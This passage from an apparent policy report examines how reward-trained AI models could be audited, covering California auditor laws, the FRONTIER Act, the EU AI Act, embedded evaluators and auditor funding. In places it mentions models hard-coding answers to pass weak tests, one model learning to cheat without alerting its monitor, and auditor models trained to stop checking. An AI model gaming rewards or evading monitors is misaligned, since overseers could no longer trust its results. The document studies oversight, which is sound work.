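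The scope of a reward audit therefore depends on the wording of the developer's framework. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it monitors its model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage, and that no grader may read the chain of thought during training. An auditor checking compliance then has a strong reason to ask what each grader received. If the developer writes only that it "uses appropriate monitoring", the auditor can confirm that some monitoring exists and may never need to look at a grader.

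A developer that makes detailed promises therefore gets a more thorough audit and has more chances to fail it, so developers will probably promise less. Public pressure may discourage this, because developers have to publish their frameworks and readers can compare companies' promises, but few readers would notice if a framework didn't mention graders.

### Who may audit in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates everyone who sells a certain kind of AI audit, and SB 813 creates an official credential for auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. Neither law gives auditors the right to enter a company or see its records.

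Both laws apply to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined it as a check of whether the model itself met minimum requirements for qualities such as safety and reliability. The final definition fits an audit of the procedure for approving graders. It fits less well with an audit that counts how many passing episodes contain hacks, unless compliance with a state law, or with a framework that state law makes binding, depends on that number.

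From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these rules for registered auditors:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
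- It can't audit a system or control that it helped to design or run.
- Nobody may work on the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while it is under way.
- The auditor must keep its report, and the documents needed to show the basis of its results, for at least ten years.

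The final law lets auditors apply for a job at the audited company the day after the audit ends. An earlier draft barred them from joining the company for 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards.

Under AB 1405, the audit report must describe anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". An auditor who asked for training episodes and got only a summary would have to say so in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

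SB 813 calls officially credentialed auditors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency weighs an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for failings such as misleading reports, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature each year.

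SB 813 doesn't require companies to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing or running a model in the state. The incentive to get an audit is supposed to come from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

That is much weaker than the first draft, which would have given developers of certified models an affirmative defence. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves the harm. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut. A law firm's article on Mondaq says courts may now treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the firm finds the exact meaning unclear. An audit could also hurt a developer. If an auditor had warned that a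 grader rewarded dangerous behaviour and the company did nothing, the plaintiff would surely want to use that warning as evidence.

### The executive order and its experts

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to implement them sooner. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. The original deadlines were in January 2028 and January 2029. The order does not change the date from which it is illegal to work as an auditor without registering.

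The order also asked for advice on stronger measures, including whether to put IVOs inside the leading companies' laboratories. It didn't impose any of those measures on developers (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

Newsom released the experts' recommendations on 18 November. The experts want California to set baseline standards for all AI companies and, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), to require independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". A law that followed this recommendation closely could cover rewards, because an auditor can hardly verify how a model was trained by reinforcement learning without examining what was rewarded. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic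 releases* reports that the experts also recommend licensing auditors, considering whether state officials should assign them, and cutting the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

These are proposals for legislation, and California's legislators can't introduce new bills until they return on 7 December.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed American text on what an auditor may see. The bill would create two kinds of check, depending on a developer's size over the previous three years.

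| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and risk reduction good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
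| Who gets the report | The company, which publishes a redacted copy | The company and the Commerce Department at the same time, with a redacted copy for the public |

The assessment would remove much of the incentive to promise less, because an IVO could call a vague framework inadequate, while an auditor of compliance has to take the framework as it is. The IVO would also have to send a new report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer held. For a model that keeps training, this would work better than a yearly opinion.

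For both checks, the developer would have to give timely access to materials, records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the work. This wording is broad enough to cover reward code and episode logs. Any dispute would be over whether they are necessary, since the bill is about catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised conduct by a model, or a model that escapes control.

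An IVO would have a good case for asking whether any grader had read the chain of thought if the developer relied on the chain of thought to catch a model evading control. It would have a harder time justifying questions about the list-searching task and its three weak tests. A model that hard-codes answers there harms nobody, so the IVO would have to argue that rewarding this may teach a broader tendency to cheat, and the evidence for that is mixed.

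In a compliance audit, the developer could also require on-site review and restrict the auditor from taking notes or copying and keeping material, on grounds such as trade secrets or security. For assessments by IVOs, restrictions would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the report would have to describe any serious limit on access.

OpenAI supports independent review of this kind. It had not previously backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, and it has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* reported that the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Obernolte and Trahan's wider package would also override, for three years, state laws on how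 companies build models. Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters, so the Illinois audit could be replaced before it has been used much.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

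1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from both sets of auditors.

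The accord has no legal force and no penalties, and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't define independence, name a testing method or require companies to publish the results. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms, which is roughly how METR already worked.

The first layer at least mentions training. A company that took it seriously could include its checks for leaking or exploitable graders among the controls that the outside auditor tests. But a company could also limit the testing to the cyber, biological and chemical dangers that the accord names.

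Governments have made a similar commitment in general terms. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI.

### What the European Union asks about training

The EU's AI Act is the only instrument here that directly requires providers to document what a model's training was for. Under Article 53, a provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, which include the design of the training process, the methods used, the key choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

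For a reward-trained model, a full answer to that last point would give the reward. The provider of a model trained on the invented version 7 could write down the formula and explain why code quality gets a weight of 0.3. Or it could write only that it trained the model to produce correct, well-written code, which would also address the question, but an auditor would learn almost nothing about hard-coding from it. Annex XI also asks for "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". An official might read this as including the weights in a reward, but a provider could say that it refers to the model's own parameters or settings.

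In 2025 the Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its documentation form calls for only a general description of the main stages of training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before its release, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. These tests cover the model but not its rewards or graders, and neither do the access levels that Charnock and colleagues designed to fit the code.

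The European Commission has broader powers than any private auditor. It can ask a provider for additional information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it is investigating systemic risks, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". A provider might argue that this covers the model's code but not the graders used to train it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

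### One deleted log

To see how the rules apply when a record is missing, suppose an auditor arrives in March 2028 to check a claim that no grader read the model's chain of thought in run 12. The engineers are cooperative, but their software automatically deletes files after 90 days, and in January it deleted the grader inputs and every version of the reward except the latest.

This table compares what each text would require, treating the FRONTIER bill as if it had become law and taken effect in time.

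| Text | Closest rule on keeping records | Did the developer have to keep the deleted files? | Could the auditor have demanded them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Follows the same template as SB 53 | No express duty | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | "Retention, and publication requirements for audit results" | Not under those words | Perhaps, if the framework promised to keep graders away from the reasoning |
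| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditor keeps its evidence for ten years | No | No |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | None for developers | No | No |
| FRONTIER, compliance audit | The developer keeps the audit report while a frontier model is in use, plus five years | No | Yes, if "reasonably necessary" |
| FRONTIER, IVO assessment | Both sides keep "materials supporting the report" for five years | Only if they supported an earlier report | Yes, if "reasonably necessary" |
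| White House accord | None | No | Only if the company had agreed |
| EU AI Act | Up-to-date technical documentation | Only a description of the training | No, but the Commission or its experts might |
| EU Code of Practice | Old versions of the documentation, for ten years after release | Only a description of the training | Not expressly |

The Illinois entry quotes the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Keeping an audit's results is much easier than keeping the evidence behind them. The auditor in this example could report that it couldn't confirm the claim, which would embarrass the developer if the framework had included that claim. But a rule about audit results wouldn't make the deletion unlawful.

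California's ten-year rule covers the auditor's records, not the developer's. If the auditor had visited in December and read 300 episodes, it would have to keep whatever it needed to show how it reached its conclusion for ten years. The developer could delete the other ten million episodes the next day. A second auditor could then check whether the first had judged its sample correctly, but couldn't draw a new sample or look for leaks that the first had missed in an environment.

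The five-year rule for IVOs in the FRONTIER bill comes closest to what an audit of rewards needs, because it binds the developer as well as the auditor and covers supporting material. But records become "materials supporting the report" only when an assessor uses them. If a developer deletes logs after 90 days and reports come every six months, half of the logs could be gone before the assessor asks for them, unless the assessor's ongoing monitoring captured them first. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, but the records needed to do that might no longer exist.

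The EU's rule has the opposite weakness. Developers must document every general-purpose model, whether or not anyone audits it, but the documentation can be accurate and still leave out the changes that matter. If engineers replaced version 7 of the reward with version 8 before release, documentation of the final design might omit version 7, even though that was the version that rewarded hard-coding.

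Lawsuits may preserve more records than any of these audit rules. American courts generally expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can foresee being sued. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents, so records that bear on those attacks, possibly including training records, should be safe from routine deletion. But the duty doesn't cover records deleted before a lawsuit was foreseeable, and a lawsuit lets the other side's lawyers and experts see the evidence, not an auditor trying to prevent the next incident.

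If Congress passed the FRONTIER bill, the Commerce Department could close some of these gaps through regulations. It would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a list of training records that an IVO must be able to inspect. California's agency can do less. Its criteria, due in May, can require an IVO to state which records it needs before it gives an opinion, but they apply to auditors, and SB 813 doesn't let the agency require developers to keep records.

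## Who should carry out the audits, and who should pay for them?

Most current laws let the developer choose the auditor. The candidates are the developer's own staff, evaluators who work inside the company but for someone else, non-profit groups, commercial firms, licensed private verifiers and a public body. The candidates who know most about the rewards a company uses in training also tend to be the most dependent on that company.

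### The developer's own staff

An internal audit team can read every grader without raising trade-secret concerns, and it can keep pace with training. Insiders built OpenAI's scan for graders that had read the chain of thought, and insiders ran the checks behind Avalon-M1's 305 fixes, work that an outside auditor visiting once a year could not have done.

Brundage and colleagues object that outsiders are right to distrust companies that audit themselves, given the record in other industries. A company could respond by having its internal audit team report to the board, so that executives who want to release a model can't suppress a bad finding. Even then, managers may control the team members' careers, so the team can help an external auditor but can't replace one.

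Outside auditors also depend on the company's staff, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact for it.

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

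Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

OpenAI says that all three of the safety researchers it fired repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an internal investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator and beyond what they had described in their public letter. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and says it agrees with the letter about working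 with outside assessors. OpenAI doesn't describe the further breach in the statement, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

In either case, engineers who don't know which answers could get them fired will say as little as possible, and the auditor may miss faults that come to light only when someone answers a question fully. A developer could reduce this risk by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an auditor, and by requiring a board committee to review any dismissal of the auditor's main contacts.

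### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work for another organisation but are based in the developer's offices, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that they can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind those models, and talk directly to staff.

Anthropic announced in October that it had given a METR team this kind of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and METR can publish without prior approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. These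 terms are clearly better than those of METR's study of research acceleration, in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

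Apollo's task comes closest to an audit of rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas, the first of which is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms that control them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo could then check whether attempts in which a model undermined its oversight received higher rewards than their group's average. METR's published reviews don't describe any similar work.

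The table draws on these announcements, on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Access closest to the rewards | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no model architecture |
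| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Rewards, reasoning and checkpoints from training runs | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to and can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Training episodes and checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Many transcripts from training and evaluation | OpenAI approves Transluce's team; no published results on internal-only models |
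| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate (the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This limits an audit of rewards, because an engineer who thought a score looked too good would probably say so in chat.

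OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The assessors can also report some of the limits on their work. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI declined and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers can use such disclosures to judge how much to trust a conclusion, but the disclosures can't replace missing evidence. Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

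### Non-profits and commercial firms

A non-profit evaluator can refuse the developer's money. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions, according to *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware France).

An outside auditor needs the developer's permission to get access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be cautious if they want to be invited back. METR has acknowledged similar pressure on its own writing.

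In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and leave the evaluators full editorial control. A company would find it harder to punish one critical group if others were likely to report the same thing. But every extra group is another possible source of leaks, and a legal right of access would protect evaluators better than the presence of other groups.

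Commercial firms can grow faster. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, more than twice the annual budget of UK AISI.

Anthropic is paying its own evaluator, Accenture, which could compromise Accenture's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has enough other clients to survive losing Anthropic, but that may not keep it independent, since Arthur Andersen also had many clients besides Enron. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a general interest in reassuring them about the technology. *Anthropic is funding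 its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Goodfire's work raises a different doubt, about independence. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but helping engineers debug a training run is poor preparation for judging that run independently.

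### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market of private regulators, and the non-profit Fathom has a similar plan. Under such a plan, governments would set standards for outcomes and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), the kind of body that California now credentials. An IVO whose clients fell short of the standards could lose its licence. Supporters hope that elected officials will decide how much risk is acceptable while specialists compete to measure it better.

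Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy an IVO's services and would let the IVO impose penalties. Under Fathom's plan, developers opt in and get partial protection from lawsuits in return. The IVO's only real threat is to drop a paying client.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that such a market would defeat its own purpose. Scholl expects IVOs to do the least the government allows and compete on speed and cost, because doing more would lose them clients. Credit rating agencies did much the same before 2008. The threat of punishment may not help, since penalties arrive years later and are often small. For example, the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $745,000.

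Customers don't necessarily correct this, because much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people who never bought it. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire codes because a fire could hurt them, but some buyers of an AI model might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier and more features.

Assigning IVOs at random would stop developers from shopping around, as it did for polluting plants in Gujarat. Scholl objects that this also removes the competition that is supposed to improve the science. The two goals do conflict if IVOs can compete only for clients. An assigning body could instead give more work to IVOs that find more planted faults, or whose verdicts are confirmed when someone repeats the audit. IVOs would then compete to be accurate, provided that the assigning body can measure accuracy.

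### A public body, or an auditor of auditors

A government agency doesn't need to win the developer as a client. Legislators can also give it powers that no private auditor has, such as the power to demand records and punish refusals. The agency can handle material too sensitive for a private firm, including evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for the expertise, capacity and speed that audits require. UK AISI, which reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, shows that a government can hire good people, though its American counterpart had substantially less. Government auditors can also be independent of companies without being independent of politicians, as the dispute over the latest American inspections of accounting firms suggests.

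Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do the audits and that a non-profit body inspect the auditors, as one already does for American accounting firms. The government would have the final say on the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also arrange for a second team to reread episodes that an auditor had classified, but this would require direct access to the developer's records, and the accounting inspectors don't have comparable access.

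### Five sources of money

If the developer pays for the audit, as audited companies do in finance, the cost falls on the company that creates the risk, and the audit is rarely short of money. But the auditor is then tempted to please its client. Cooling-off periods and disclosure of payments reduce that temptation but don't remove it.

A pooled fund would let AI companies pay for audits without choosing their auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

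The sum looks adequate, since even the smallest contribution would buy about ten AAL-2 audits at roughly $1 million each. But the formula needs revising, because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending of its own. The plan would also start through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and rely on voluntary contributions. A company unhappy with its assessor could stop paying, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

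Insurers have a financial reason to assess risks accurately, since they lose money if they underestimate them. Brundage and colleagues call them natural clients for auditors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could cut premiums for companies that pass credible assessments. They add that AI risks may be too widespread to insure like car accidents, and that strong liability laws would have to come first. Insurers also care only about losses they have to cover, so they might pay for tests of a model that controls machinery but see no reason to read ten million training episodes from a coding environment.

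Philanthropy has kept evaluators independent of developers' money, and donors can fund research that has no paying client. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too small and unpredictable to support a whole industry. Government funding can last longer, but a new administration can cut it.

Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence about the alternatives. That caution is reasonable for the details of how auditors are paid, but the Gujarat experiment is a good reason to stop letting developers choose and pay their own auditors.

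### Why paying only for faults can fail

In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) uses game theory to show how paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch can destroy the market for good audits.

In the model, a careful auditor spends one unit of money on better methods and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless auditor spends nothing extra and catches none of them. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but companies can, and they decide how safely to behave after seeing which kind they have. The government has 1.2 units to offer per company.

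A bounty pays the auditor only for catching unsafe behaviour. Under what Bova calls vigilant incentives, every auditor is paid but loses the payment if the government finds that the auditor missed something. The auditor's profit then depends on what companies do.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Vigilant: careful auditor | Vigilant: careless auditor |
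|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The most important case is the last row, where a careful auditor deters companies from cutting corners, and so finds nothing and earns no bounty. Careless auditors do better, so other auditors copy them, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a careful auditor never collects it here. Vigilant incentives instead pay the careful auditor for the deterrence.

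As the first row shows, a careless auditor still earns more than a careful one under vigilant incentives if companies are always safe. Auditing standards can then slip until some company takes advantage.

Bova also finds that private auditors with these incentives balance risk against overregulation much better than a government that regulates companies directly. The scheme still requires the government to find out what auditors missed. It could plausibly do so after a public accident, but a grader that read the chain of thought may never cause a visible incident. Someone would therefore have to repeat some of the audits, which gives the proposed auditor of auditors a second purpose. The simulations also assumed 50 AI companies, and the benefits shrank with only ten. Fewer than ten developers are at the frontier, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, although the basic trap doesn't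 depend on them.

### Too few auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced models. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. If Apollo were still that size, the six people it had at OpenAI for four months would be 30% to 40% of its staff.

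The security specialist Jacob Krell says of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. That is probably right if the team tries to cover everything. A team that checks one claim, such as whether any grader read the model's reasoning, needs far fewer people because software can do most of the scanning.

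Money won't solve the shortage quickly. Many people who understand large training runs work for the developers, and Koivula and Tlaie note that those who leave may still own shares in their old employer that they can't sell for some time. An auditor who hires them for their skill also takes on their conflict of interest. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the broader guidelines for policymakers by O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and colleagues also call for expertise in fields from privacy to mental health.

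### AI systems as auditors

AI systems will have to do much of the reading, as they did in METR's investigation at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later complained that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Training a better AI auditor by reinforcement learning runs into the same trap as the bounty. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, studied a pair of models, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to challenge them. In their theory, the auditor's expected gain from a challenge is

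$$M = C - K - p\,(C+F)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the solver's answers that are good, $C$ is the auditor's reward for catching a bad one, $K$ is the amount subtracted for each challenge, and $F$ is the penalty for challenging a good answer. Suppose $C$ = 1, $K$ = 0.1 and $F$ = 0.2. The auditor's expected gain from a challenge is then 0.9 − 1.2$p$, which is zero when 75% of answers are good. Above that share, the auditor learns during training to stop checking, and the solver can then give more bad answers without being caught.

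Agarwal and colleagues' remedy is to keep changing the rewards. In their experiment, a solver wrote code or declined to answer, and an auditor could write one test meant to expose a bug. After each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair did on a separate set of tasks.

The share of those tasks with a wrong solution fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The paper's headline reduction of 52% compares that final rate with 59.8%, the best final rate among methods with fixed rewards or no auditor. On a different coding benchmark, wrong solutions were 32% less common than with a simple fixed reward, but the solver also declined far more often and solved fewer tasks overall. Each method had a single training run on a small model, so the result is promising but preliminary.

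The experiment also had a reliable way to tell whether code was correct, because the researchers could run tests on it. If they had used only the three weak tests on one long list, the hard-coded function described earlier would have counted as correct. Joint training also takes away the auditor's independence, because the solver learns what that auditor misses, much as OpenAI's model learned to cheat without alerting its monitor. A developer can use such a pair to improve its model, but an outside auditor needs a checker that took no part in training.

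Planting faults could keep that checker searching for them. In the example above, if 30% of the answers it saw contained a fault, real or planted, challenging answers would still be its better strategy. But it might learn to recognise the planted faults, so the auditor should copy them from real incidents and vary them. People should also read a random sample of the episodes that the checker cleared, because reading only those it flagged would not reveal the faults it missed.

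### Matching the work to the auditor

No candidate suits every part of an audit of a reward-trained model. One sensible division would be the following.

| Task | What it requires | Who could do it | Who could check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous checks of rewards and graders | Knowledge of the code, automated scans, constant access | The developer's internal team | Embedded evaluators, who plant leaks and read grader inputs |
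| Verification of records | Skill with training systems, the right to choose samples and rerun steps | A commercial firm or IVO that the developer didn't choose | The auditor of auditors, by repeating part of the work |
| Independent tests of the model | Research skill, access to checkpoints, freedom to publish | Several non-profit evaluators | Other evaluators and academics |
| Secret material and suspected deception | Legal power to demand evidence, strong security | A public body | Courts and legislators |

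The first task goes to insiders because engineers may change a grader several times a week. The second suits a commercial firm because much of it is routine, and someone else can reproduce it exactly. Testing the model takes more imagination, so several small groups with different ideas are likely to find more problems than one large firm would.

Despite their disputes, Brundage and colleagues, Koivula and Tlaie, the letter's signatories and Anthropic all want outsiders to see non-public information and evaluators to be free of conflicts of interest. None of them considers it ideal for the developer to pay the evaluators.

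Proposals conflict over how close an auditor should get to a developer. Koivula and Tlaie want to rotate assessors before they become dependent on the developer, but an embedded team may need months to learn how the developer's training software works, and rotation loses that knowledge. Replacing part of the team at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

Proposals also differ on how much auditors should disclose. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues think auditors need to keep some methods private, because a developer that knows the tests can prepare for them. Auditors could publish methods they no longer use and show current ones only to the body that inspects the auditors.

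People who want stricter audits disagree about the effects of making them mandatory. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from treating tests as a performance. O'Shaughnessy warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes. The law could require the parts of an audit that don't depend on a company's goodwill, such as keeping grader inputs and letting an auditor sample every environment, and leave the more exploratory research to voluntary agreements.
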